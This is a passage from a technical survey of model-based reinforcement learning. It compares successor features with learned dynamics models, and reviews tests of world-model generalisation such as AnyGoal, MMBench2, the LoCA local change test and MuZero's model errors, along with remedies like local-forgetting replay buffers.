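| Diffuser, planning with a learned trajectory model | 85.3 | 14% |

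MPPI (model predictive path integral control) is the sampling method PLDM uses. MPPI with a learned model did so poorly that Tirinzoni and colleagues left it out of their main results. Even with the oracle model, MPPI earned only 71 percent of TD3's reward, so model error can't be the only problem for planners on this task. FB-CPR took 12 seconds to infer a task vector and complete a 300-step episode. MPPI with the oracle model took at least 30 minutes, and Diffuser took about five hours.

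FB-CPR's advantage over the learned planners partly reflects how the agents were trained. The planners learned from a fixed dataset that combined FB-CPR's experience with replayed human motions, while FB-CPR collected its own experience as it learned. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a version of FB on a fixed dataset of 30 million transitions from an FB-CPR agent, it also did substantially worse than FB-CPR. The comparison with the planners shows that a learned family of policies can outperform planning with a learned model on a body that is hard to control, but it does not isolate the benefit of predicting which states a policy will visit over the long term.

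Evaluators found FB-CPR's movements more human-like than TD3's in 83 percent of the reward tasks. However, the agent struggled with motions far from the human recordings, such as moving on the ground. It sensed only its own body, so it could not navigate around obstacles or handle objects.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) used a related FB method on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. One policy could track motions, reach poses and optimize rewards without retraining.

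### What these methods give up

Successor features avoid rollouts at test time, so one-step prediction errors do not compound then. But errors can still accumulate during training, because each long-term prediction is trained toward a target that includes a later prediction. If the learned features ψ violate their Bellman equation by at most ε everywhere, the error in ψ can reach ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 100ε at γ = 0.99.

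FB also has more to learn than a world model. Touati and colleagues point out that a world model needs only one-step transitions, which do not depend on the policy, while FB must summarize the long-term future for a wide range of policies. If the reward falls outside the span of the features, or the best behaviour falls outside the trained family of policies, the agent cannot search for a better plan as it could with a dynamics model. Both approaches depend on the coverage of their training data.

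Changes in the dynamics are a greater problem. A new wall can change how often a policy visits cells far from it, which makes many successor features wrong. HILP's distances became wrong in a similar way in Sobal and colleagues' new mazes.

An agent can partly avoid this if it trains under several kinds of dynamics and takes a description of them as input. In *Robust Successor Features* (2026), agents learned in four versions of a random grid world, with two settings for the transitions and two for the reward. On new versions, ordinary universal successor features had an average value error of 0.131, substantially higher than that of a network that also received the transition settings. That network was given the correct settings at test time and didn't have to infer them. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) adds an estimator that infers the dynamics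 from experience, which made FB's zero-shot return up to twice as high.

### When successor features contain a model

Lehnert and Littman (2019) showed in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the distinction between successor features and a one-step model depends on what the features have to predict. If the features are fixed and predict the reward linearly, learning linear successor features gives exactly the same value estimates as ordinary linear value learning on the same experience. In that case, the learning process is model-free.

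The link to models appears when a state's features must also predict their own successor features linearly. Let Tₐ be the matrix that predicts the average next features after action a, and let Ψₐ be the matrix that predicts the discounted sum of features, including the current ones, if the agent then acts at random. In the exact case,

Ψₐ = I + γ Tₐ Ψ̄

where I is the identity matrix and Ψ̄ is the average of Ψₐ over actions. Given the matrices Ψₐ, one can solve for every Tₐ as long as Ψ̄ has an inverse. The successor features of one random policy then contain a one-step model of the latent state. With a reward predictor, that model can predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions and evaluate other policies. But the agent has to extract the model and plan with it, which loses the speed advantage of successor features.

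Lehnert and Littman tested how well such features transfer when both the rewards and the transitions change. They compressed a grid of 100 cells into 50 features and reused the features in a second grid with different barriers and rewards. The agent learned its behaviour in the second grid from new data, so only the state representation carried over. It often found a nearly optimal policy with less data than an agent that learned a complete transition table from scratch. Features trained to predict optimal values in the first grid almost always led to failure in the second, because they grouped cells that now needed different actions.

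An experiment with a combination lock showed the limits of this kind of transfer. The lock had three dials with five positions each, and one dial spun at random. By learning to ignore that dial, the agent could reduce 125 states to 25. This helped on a new lock with a different combination and one dial turning the other way, as long as the same dial spun at random. When a different dial did, the representation left out information the agent needed, and the agent learned more slowly than it would have without compression.

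## Tests of dynamics models on unfamiliar states and actions

Unlike successor features, a one-step dynamics model doesn't assume a particular policy, but an agent still learns it from data that some policy collected. If that policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, the data contains little information about what the other actions would do there.

### Learning what usually happens next

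Suppose a policy π collected the data in an environment with transition probabilities T. Averaging over the policy's actions gives the marginalized transition:

T^π(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s′|s, a)

T^π is the probability of each next state given the current state and the policy, but not the action. When the policy's actions are predictable, a model can fit the data by learning T^π and ignoring its action input.

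On the five-by-five board, an agent that circles through A jumps to A′ and then moves north four times. In those four cells, north is the only recorded action, so a model that predicts "one cell north" there, whatever the action, has zero training error. The model also predicts a step north when a planner evaluates a step east, so every plan appears to follow the loop. Occasional exploration provides only a weak training signal to correct this. If the agent goes north 97 percent of the time, a model that ignores the action is still right 97 percent of the time.

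### AnyGoal: familiar parts in new combinations

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models have this problem. They trained the models on recordings of goal-directed behaviour in four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), pushing a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T), inserting a peg into a slot (Insert-Peg) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). They then tested the models without further training on eight variants with the same physics but different goals.

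In four variants, the agent only moves through free space. It follows a triangular route (TR-Route), steers around the T-block (Avoid-T), moves an arm around the target box without touching the peg (Avoid-Peg), or moves and turns a gripper without touching the cube (Cube-Hop). The other four require contact with an object. The agent lays the T-block across the target to form a plus sign (Stack-T), pushes it away from the target (Anti-goal), pulls the peg out (Extract-Peg), or grips the cube by opposite edges (Cube-Diagonal).

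Statistical checks confirmed that the positions, angles and actions in each variant were individually familiar, though their combinations were often rare in the training data. In the Push-T recordings, for example, an agent far from the block almost always heads toward it, but in Avoid-T it has to go elsewhere.

Nam and colleagues tested five models that learn from images. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the Sensorimotor World Model predict latent states, and the last also trains an inverse model to recover the action. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three other predictors received the true positions and angles instead of images, so their errors could not come from an encoder. All of them planned with the cross-entropy method toward a state 25 steps later in a recording.

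The table shows planning success in percent. The true-state columns are for a predictor with LeWorldModel's transformer design. Its error over five environment steps is relative to its error on the original task.

| Task | True-state error | True state | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 1 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| TR-Route (free space) | 0.05 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
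| Push-T | 1 | 93 | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 |
| Avoid-T (free space) | 1.2 | 100 | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 476 | 71 | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 |
| Anti-goal (contact) | 52 | 81 | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 |
| Insert-Peg | 1 | 74 | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 |
| Avoid-Peg (free space) | 1.5 | 92 | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 54 | 17 | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 |
| Cube | 1 | 30 | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 |
| Cube-Hop (free space) | 14 | 95 | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 |
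| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 940 | 19 | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 |

With all three true-state predictors, planning in free space worked at least as well as on the original task, but success fell on every contact variant. Contact made the prediction error of the two transformer predictors 10 to 1,000 times larger. The third predictor, a small version of DriftWorld, had a lower error on Cube-Diagonal than on Cube, but its error on Cube was already about a thousand times that of the transformers.

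The largest ratios are partly due to the predictors' low error on familiar data. On Push-T, the mean squared error on familiar data was 0.000005, so a 476-fold increase brings it to only about 0.0024. On Cube-Hop, the error rose 14-fold even in free space, yet planning success more than tripled. Many routes lead to a goal in free space, so a planner can tolerate some errors. The contact goals may also be harder to reach with any model, but the comparison doesn't include planning with the real simulator, which would have shown how much harder.

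Avoid-T requires only simple movement, and planning with the true state always succeeded, but planning from images succeeded only 27 percent of the time with LeWorldModel and never with DriftWorld. Nam and colleagues note that a new combination of familiar positions can produce an image unlike any in training, which the encoder may represent incorrectly. That can't explain why LeWorldModel and DriftWorld planned less successfully in TR-Route, where every image was of a familiar kind and prediction errors were about the same or lower. Their latent or pixel distances may have been poor measures of progress toward the goal.

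### Do the models respond to the action?

Nam and colleagues tested for the shortcut directly. They held a training state fixed, replaced the recorded action with alternatives (nine for Push-T), and measured how far each replacement moved the internal representation of a model with LeWorldModel's architecture. If the model had learned only T^π, the representation would not move at all.

The response was weaker where the recorded behaviour was most predictable, such as far from the block in Push-T. This fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it. A low score doesn't always mean the prediction is wrong, because an action can have little real effect, as when a wall blocks the agent.

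### When new combinations need no extrapolation

Nam and colleagues also give a condition under which a model can predict new combinations correctly. Suppose that part k of the next state depends on only a few of the current variables, uₖ:

zₖ,ₜ₊₁ = Tₖ,ᵣ(uₖ,ₜ)

The index r is the kind of interaction, such as free motion or contact. A combination of all the variables may be new even though the training data contains every uₖ it involves. If the model has learned each rule correctly on the training data and identifies the kind of interaction correctly, it does not need to extrapolate. Its total error is then at most √(Σ εₖ²), where εₖ is the largest error of rule k on its training inputs.

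On the five-by-five board, leaving aside A and B, the next row depends only on the current row and the action, and the next column only on the current column and the action. Trying all four actions in each of the five cells on a diagonal covers every such pair, so in principle 20 cell-action pairs could be enough to predict the outcomes of all 100. But row and column numbers always match on the diagonal, so this data doesn't show whether the next row depends on the current row or the current column, and the same is true of the next column. The condition assumes that the model already represents these dependencies correctly.

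The condition is harder to meet when the agent touches the T-block. In free space, the agent's next position doesn't depend on the block's angle. During a push, the block's motion depends jointly on the agent's position, the agent's action and the block's angle, so a new combination of the three is a new input to the rule.

### Losing the effects of actions in the encoder

The training objective can cause similar failures even without a gap in the data. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an encoder that gives the same latent state to the outcomes of two different actions. The forward model can then predict that latent state perfectly, but a planner can't tell the actions apart.

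An inverse model, which predicts the action from the states before and after it, reveals the lost information. If its input is the same for actions a₁ and a₂, which have d components and occur with probabilities p and 1 − p, its mean squared error is at least p(1 − p)‖a₁ − a₂‖²/d. For equally likely pushes of −1 and +1, the best guess is 0, so the error is at least 1.

Shi and colleagues added this action-prediction loss to LeWorldModel and trained it on Push-T recordings with either one visual appearance or 24. The movements were identical in both datasets. The extra loss raised planning success from 72.2 to 87.5 percent with one appearance and from 9.1 to 77.2 percent with 24. When they shuffled the action labels, success was 9.4 percent, so the benefit depended on correct labels.

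Dividing the same recordings among 24 appearances leaves less data for each, so coverage may contribute to the problem, but the improvement required no new data. The loss helped much less on appearances absent from training, where success rose only from 4.2 to 13.4 percent. It also doesn't solve the problem of contact, since the Sensorimotor World Model uses a similar loss and still fell from 85 to 32 percent on Stack-T.

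### A large model on ten unseen tasks

A broader training set might remove such gaps. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, built MMBench2, a dataset with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, along with the actions and rewards. It mixes expert, random, deliberately disturbed and human behaviour. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks, following the design of Dreamer 4, and held out ten. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but depart from the real dynamics, and they distinguish three types:

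- **Perceptual.** The encoder and decoder misrepresent the current image before any prediction takes place. An unseen maze may come back with the walls of a training maze.
- **Action-marginalized.** The predicted next state hardly depends on the action, as with T^π. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error rises.
- **Scene-diverging.** A rollout arrives at an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

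Three proposed signals estimate a dynamics model's error without comparing its predictions to a correct answer. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the state changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during successive denoising steps. The third measures how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. Once divided by the typical amount of motion in the task, each signal had a correlation with rollout error of about 0.80 in magnitude, over 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks.

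The main problem on the ten unseen tasks was perception. Reconstruction quality fell from 38 to 17 decibels, a more than hundredfold increase in squared pixel error. An existing video encoder, Wan 2.1, scored about 36.5 decibels on both sets of tasks, so training on more varied images can largely prevent this failure.

Hansen and Wang then fine-tuned the model on 50 trajectories per task from various sources. To collect its own data, the agent looked for action sequences on which its error signal was high. Rollout quality is measured in decibels relative to repeating the last frame, and the planning score runs from 0 to 1.

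| Fine-tuning data | Rollout quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Self-collected | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The model scored 0.276 zero-shot, compared with 0.118 for random behaviour without a model, so some of what it had learned carried over. That score is low, but the same model scored only 0.256 on ten tasks from its training set. The two sets differ in difficulty, so unfamiliarity may not be the main reason for the low score. Each score averages only three episodes per task.

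The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions. Expert data may therefore have helped by improving this starting point as well as the dynamics model. This could also explain why fine-tuning on random actions made the predicted video much better but planning worse.

### Is coverage the main cause?

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. In support, they report that further training with equal sampling from every task, instead of favouring tasks with long episodes, improved all three error signals and raised rollout quality by 0.88 decibels without new data. But the number of frames recorded for a task was little better than chance at predicting action-marginalized or scene-diverging failures, so the total amount of data is evidently a poor measure of coverage.

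Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, varying how often the recorded policy departed from its default action. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. Their bound on regret multiplies the model's average error by a measure of how poorly the data covers the decision. If the best action makes up a share q of the data and the planner never takes it, that factor is at least 1/√q, which is 2 when q is 25 percent and about 14 when q is 0.5 percent.

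In a simulated block-pushing task, regret was near zero when a quarter of the clips departed from the default, 0.25 when 5 percent did, and 0.73 when 0.5 percent did. Giving more weight to rare actions in training reduced regret to 0.17 at 5 percent but made no difference at 0.5 percent. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions at 0.5 percent reduced regret to 0.29, compared with 0.38 after adding 300 clips from the original policy. This is good evidence that gaps in coverage cause bad decisions. But reweighting reduced regret at the lowest level in two other domains, so a model can sometimes make better use of a few examples.

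Video quality was a poor predictor of decision quality. The 22 percent of decisions with the highest-quality predicted videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

AnyGoal shows that data coverage alone doesn't fully explain these failures. Every variant combined familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, but planning with the true-state predictors worked well in free space and worse during contact. The effect of a gap in coverage therefore depends on the structure of the dynamics. Shi and colleagues' results show that the training objective matters too, because it determines whether a model retains the effects of actions that are in the data. Nam and colleagues did not add contact data to their training sets, so AnyGoal can't show how much of the failure better coverage would remove. The evidence suggests that missing data causes many of these failures, but that the dynamics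 and the model's design determine which data is necessary.

### Detecting errors without labels

Detecting wrong predictions could help a planner avoid some bad decisions. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) trained a separate detector for DINO-WM using only real transitions. It added noise to the latent state of the real next image and trained a network to predict the direction back to the original, given the current latent state. When the network is applied to a prediction, it outputs a vector for each image patch. Long vectors indicate an implausible prediction and show where the error is, and a small step along the vectors can correct it.

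Alrasheed and colleagues counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong. The detector gave a wrong prediction a higher score than a correct one 80 percent of the time in a test with a wall and 69 percent of the time in a maze (chance is 50 percent), but it was better at locating errors in the maze. Single corrections reduced the latent error by 6.4 percent with the wall and 3.0 percent in the maze. Both environments are simple and deterministic, and Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether the corrections improve planning.

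The detector checks whether the predicted state could follow from the current one under at least one action, so it would miss a model that predicts a valid step north when the agent has chosen east. A check with an inverse model, meant to catch such errors, performed at chance level. According to Alrasheed and colleagues, this was because DINO-WM's wrong predictions usually still matched the action, which left few such errors to catch.

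### Inferring changed dynamics from recent experience

When the dynamics change, even training data that fully covers the old environment is not enough. The model has to infer the change from recent transitions, as with the wind on the five-by-five board.

*Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model called CaDM. An encoder summarizes the last few state changes and their accompanying actions in a context vector c. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state, the action and c, and a backward model predicts the current state from the next one, the action and c. Both must predict several consecutive transitions with the same c, which encourages the encoder to capture lasting properties such as mass.

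Lee and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots with varying body masses, then tested them on masses moderately or far outside the training range. One agent planned with an ensemble of dynamics models and the known reward function. The researchers also gave a context vector to PPO, a model-free method.

| Agent | Cheetah, training | Cheetah, moderate | Cheetah, far | Humanoid, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
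| Ensemble planner | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 | 759 |
| Ensemble planner with context | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 | 904 |
| PPO | 2,043 | 808 | 574 | 3,761 |
| PPO with context | 2,652 | 1,224 | 1,021 | 4,976 |

With context, the planner kept 86 percent of its training return on moderately unfamiliar cheetahs, compared with 46 percent without it. A single dynamics model did worse on the same test when it simply received the past transitions as extra inputs. GrBAL and ReBAL, two earlier methods that adapt a model's weights or its recurrent memory to recent experience, also did worse than an ordinary model on this test.

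PPO did much better than the planner on the humanoid, with or without context, although results varied widely between runs. The benefit of context depended on how the dynamics changed. In the harder test on a cheetah with a disabled joint, context raised the planner's return only from 1,228 to 1,294. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* uses a similar idea to adapt FB.

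## Tests that separate dynamics, reward and value predictions

In AnyGoal the experimenters chose the goal, and Lee and colleagues gave their planner the true reward function, so neither test could reveal errors in a learned reward predictor or value function. An agent that also learns these can predict the next state correctly and still choose a bad action if they are wrong.

Suppose the reward at A on the five-by-five board drops from 10 to zero, and the agent's dynamics model is perfect. If its reward predictor still gives 10 for A, a planner will walk there and receive no reward. If the reward predictor is up to date but the value function is not, a planner that looks one step ahead from the cell between A and B compares 22.0 (0.9 × 24.4) for going west to A with 17.5 (0.9 × 19.4) for going east to B. It also walks to A, lands on A′ without a reward, and follows the old values north again.

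An observer would see the same useless loop in both cases. If only the dynamics model were wrong, the agent would aim for the right cell but might end up in another. To find the faulty part, researchers can compare each part's predictions with the truth, or replace one part with a correct version and see whether the agent improves.

### A reward that changes in one place

The local change test, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The LoCA Regret*, changes a single reward and measures whether the agent adjusts its behaviour everywhere. Neuroscientists use similar experiments to detect model-based behaviour in people and animals. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and no other rewards. The test has three phases:

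1. The agent trains across the whole environment, where T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, until its learned parts stop changing.
2. T1 now pays only 1. The agent starts every episode close to T1, in a zone that it can't leave except by reaching T1, so it sees the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent again trains across the whole environment. At intervals, the researchers stop the training and count how often the agent reaches T2 from the middle.

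Van Seijen and colleagues used a 25-by-4 grid and a discount factor of 0.97. With this discount, a reward twice as large as another is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away. From nearly every cell, T1 should therefore be the better choice before the change and T2 after it. An agent that learned a good model in the first phase has all the information it needs by the end of the second, so it should go to T2 from the start of the third.

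The measure is regret, which sums the agent's failures to reach T2 over the third phase's training steps. The table lists it in thousands of steps, next to the same method's regret when it learns the new task from scratch.

| Method | From scratch | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, values recomputed everywhere | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a tenth of the learning rate | 78.79 | 0.00 |
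| Learned model, value updated only in the current state | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa(λ), model-free | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning, model-free | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The slow learner in the second row also has zero regret, so the test can separate the use of a model from sample efficiency.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was at the top, and T2 was at the bottom of the valley with almost no speed. MuZero adapted better than the model-free method Sarsa(λ), with a best regret of 2.24 compared with 7.30. But halving the random exploration added at the root of its search raised the regret to 5.93, and doubling it raised the regret to 4.35.

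PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, was also tested. It plans with a latent dynamics model and a reward predictor but has no value function. PlaNet could not learn the original task, probably because reaching an end point takes 80 to 120 steps, so the test could not measure its ability to adapt.

### Four causes of failure

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test by measuring average return from states across the environment during the second phase, while the agent still trained only near T1. Most model-free agents can also relearn in the third phase, so the speed of relearning is little evidence about the model. A method passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases.

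Wan and colleagues compared three methods that store their models in tables. They used a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three methods learned the original task about equally fast, but only one passed the test. That method learned a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step. Over time, these updates spread the effect of T1's lower reward to state values throughout the grid.

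The second method had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the agent's current state. In the second phase that state was always near T1, so the values elsewhere did not change. The method can therefore fail even when its dynamics and reward predictions are correct. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero computes new value targets only for states along the trajectories it has followed.

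The third method updated random states but used a two-step model. From a state and one action, the model predicted the state two steps later and the reward collected on the way. The second action was not an input, so the predictions reflected the old policy's choice in the training data, which usually led toward T1. Van Seijen and colleagues had measured the same effect with models that predicted one, two and five steps ahead. Predicting further ahead helped the agent learn one task, lowering regret from scratch from 42.98 to 34.51. But it made the agent worse at switching to another task, raising regret after the first two phases from 1.68 to 24.87 and 34.77. Fast LeWorldModel avoids this problem because it takes all the actions as input.

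In the second phase, Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected 1 point, while the two failing model-based methods mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A partly updated agent can therefore do worse than one that has not adapted.

Two more causes appear when neural networks replace tables. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher, where a simulated two-joint arm has to hold its tip on a target. The agents saw 64×64-pixel images, and the targets, T1 and T2, were in opposite corners. Both agents learned the original task but failed after the change.

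One cause was old data in the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which both agents train. The buffer still held many visits to T1 from when its reward was 4. The reward predictor learned from old and new visits together, so it overestimated T1's reward. To fix this, Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. The prediction for T1 was then correct, but the network now trained only on data from near T1, and its predictions for the rest of the environment were badly wrong, a problem usually called catastrophic forgetting.

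The maps of predicted reward make this one of the clearest cases of a reward-prediction failure in a model-based agent. PlaNet's failure is especially informative because PlaNet has no value function or policy that could have kept the old preference for T1. But Wan and colleagues did not map the dynamics model's errors in the same way, so forgetting may have damaged that model too.

Linear Dyna, which uses a simpler kind of model, avoided the dilemma. Its predictions are weighted sums of features, and each state of the Mountain Car task activates only a few of them, so learning near T1 barely affects predictions elsewhere. The original version still failed because it planned from artificial states with a single active feature. Wan and colleagues made it plan from the features of states the agent had recently visited, and it came close to the best return soon after the task changed, even when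 they made the cart's motion random. When they replaced the linear functions with neural networks, the agent did not adapt this well with any buffer size or other setting they tried.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) solved much of this problem by changing which data the replay buffer discards (*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*). Their buffer discards the oldest experience from near the agent's current state, whereas an ordinary buffer discards the oldest experience from anywhere. New visits to T1 therefore replace old visits to T1, while the data about T2 stays.

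The buffer needs a measure of how close two states are. At the start of training, the agent acts at random and trains a network to place states one action apart close together and other states further apart. When a new experience arrives, the buffer counts the stored experiences within a fixed distance of it and drops the oldest if there are too many.

For PlaNet and Dreamer, which train on sequences, the buffer deletes only the outdated reward labels and keeps the surrounding transitions. These transitions are still correct, so the dynamics model can keep training on them.

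With this buffer, both agents came close to the best possible return on Reacher after the change. Dreamer's reward predictor gave about 1 for T1, the correct value, compared with about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. With a small ordinary buffer, it also gave about 1 for T1 but no longer predicted T2's reward correctly. A neural-network version of Dyna also passed on Mountain Car and on a small grid world seen as images. On Mountain Car, its buffer held about 30,000 experiences, while the agent still failed with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million.

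The two problems also appeared in sequence in the grid world, which has only 256 states. Agents with the largest ordinary buffers did well for a while, when their buffers held more new visits to T1 than old ones and still had some data from elsewhere. Their performance fell as the buffers discarded the data from elsewhere.

These results show that the reward failures come from how the agents train, not from a basic limit of latent world models. The tests were easy in other respects, though, because random behaviour was enough to explore the environments and Reacher takes only about 25 actions to solve. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also changed only the reward, so distances between states stayed the same. If a new wall changed those distances, the agent would have to relearn its measure of nearness. They did not test MuZero, whose failures may come from how it updates its values.

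Another remedy is to give different parts of the state space separate models, so that retraining one cannot overwrite the others. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) did this in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found that it also allowed Dyna with neural networks, PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt to local changes.

### Newer agents

More recent tests use DreamerV3 but reveal less about which part of the agent fails. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent that monitors the prediction error of its dynamics model and, when the error indicates a change, discards old experience from its replay buffer while keeping its encoder. This method suits changes in the environment's dynamics. A change like the one at T1 leaves the dynamics intact, so the agent might not detect it, and shrinking the whole buffer risks the forgetting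 that Wan and colleagues observed.

*Mars* (2024) moved an agent trained in Crafter to worlds that broke some of the game's usual rules. The agent's average reward was 11.5 in the ordinary game, 6.4 with altered survival rules, 5.3 with altered terrain, 3.0 with altered dependencies between tasks, and 1.2 with all three changes. A changed rule can invalidate the dynamics model, the reward predictor, the value function and the policy at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

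*Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the target running speed of simulated robots. If the observations don't indicate this speed, no reward predictor can be accurate until it has inferred the current task. A version of Dreamer that infers the task from recent experience had trouble with abrupt changes within an episode, so the paper proposes giving older transitions less weight in the task estimate.

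### How MuZero's model fares away from its own policy

The local change test shows that MuZero fails to adapt but does not examine its model. He et al. examined the model directly in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, and saved copies of the networks throughout training.

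They took a state and a sequence of h actions, and compared the rewards the actions really brought with the rewards the model predicted:

error = | Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |

Both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1. In Cart Pole, for example, the agent earns 1 point for each step until the pole falls. If the pole falls after five steps and the model predicts that it will stay up for eight, the error is about 3. The formula has no term for the value of the last state, so it tests the dynamics and reward predictions together but not the value function.

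The first test used the policy that was collecting the training data, which should be the easiest case. The errors were close to zero for one or a few steps, then grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested. That horizon was the same number of steps as in training, ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So MuZero's model was not fully value-equivalent even for its own policy.

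He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied. They published the errors only as graphs, without a table, and warned against comparing the size of errors between stages of training, because the agent visits different states at each stage.

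Most unlikely sequences are also bad, so errors on them might do little harm. To test models on policies worth finding, He and colleagues used a model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies that came later. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. With a 50-step horizon, the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer.

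This limits planning, because a search can't recognize a better policy if the model gives it the wrong return. He et al. measured the effect by replacing MuZero's value function with random rollouts in the model, so the learned values could not make up for the model's errors. They ran the search with either the policy prior or a uniform one, and with either the learned model or the true one.

Without the prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than search in the true model. With the prior and enough simulations, search in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though search in the true model improved on it much more. In Breakout, search in the learned model never beat the prior.

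The prior helped partly by keeping the search close to the agent's usual behaviour. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the search stayed closer to that behaviour with the prior than without it, and the sequences it examined had smaller prediction errors. Staying close is less useful when the reward changes, because the best plan may then consist of actions that the old policy rarely took.

He and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer representation of values and policies, and less by supporting real planning. That fits the matched comparison on Procgen, where training on the model's predictions raised scores on new levels more than search did. But He and colleagues tested agents without the self-predictive or reconstruction losses that improved MuZero on Procgen, and they expect that models trained with such losses might generalize better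 when data is scarce.

### Values for states that do not exist

Even a small dynamics error can do great harm if it leads to a state whose value the agent has never learned from experience. Suppose a model of the five-by-five board wrongly predicts that a step west from the left edge leads to a cell outside the board. The agent can never visit that cell, so its estimated value depends only on how the network was initialized and how it generalizes. If the network gives it a value of 30, a planning update raises the value of stepping west to 0.9 × 30 = 27. This is higher than the value of any real cell, so the agent may keep walking into the edge.

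Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call these hallucinated values in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. They hypothesize that planning harms the policy when it moves the values of real states toward the values of simulated ones. To test this, they compared ways of updating values in Dyna. An ordinary model runs forward and may predict an imaginary state, whose value then affects that of a real state. A predecessor model runs backward from a real state and predicts which state and action could have led there. If the predicted state is imaginary, the agent updates the value of that state rather than a real one, which does less harm.

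Running the model backward does not by itself prevent updates from imagined states. If the model takes two steps back from a real state and the agent updates one step at a time, the agent updates the earlier state's value using the value of the later one, which may be imaginary. Aminmansour and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards along the whole backward path and used only the value of the real state where the model started.

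The first test was a grid surrounded by cells that the agent could not enter. The model's only error was predicting that the agent could move into those cells. All values started at 1, the reward for reaching the goal. The three methods that let simulated values affect real ones soon nearly stopped improving, and they had high values along the border, where there was no reward. The multi-step backward method kept learning, as did a simpler one that took only one step back. Every method faced the same kind of model error, so whether the agent failed depended on how it used the model's predictions.

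This environment was designed to produce the problem, so the results on standard tasks matter more. In those tasks, the models learned from 100,000 recorded steps, with no errors added. In Catcher, a game of catching falling objects, and Puddleworld, a navigation task, all three vulnerable methods did worse than Q-learning without a model. The multi-step backward method did better than all of them. In Cart Pole, two of the three vulnerable methods outperformed Q-learning, so the harm depends on the task.

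Letting the models keep learning did not remove the problem in Catcher and Puddleworld, and it made some of the backward methods much worse. More experience can correct a falsely high value, because the agent goes to that place and improves its model there, but a falsely low value may last because the agent stays away. A backward model also depends on the policy that collected its data, because the agent's usual route to a state determines which state most often comes before it.

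### Values at the edge of short rollouts

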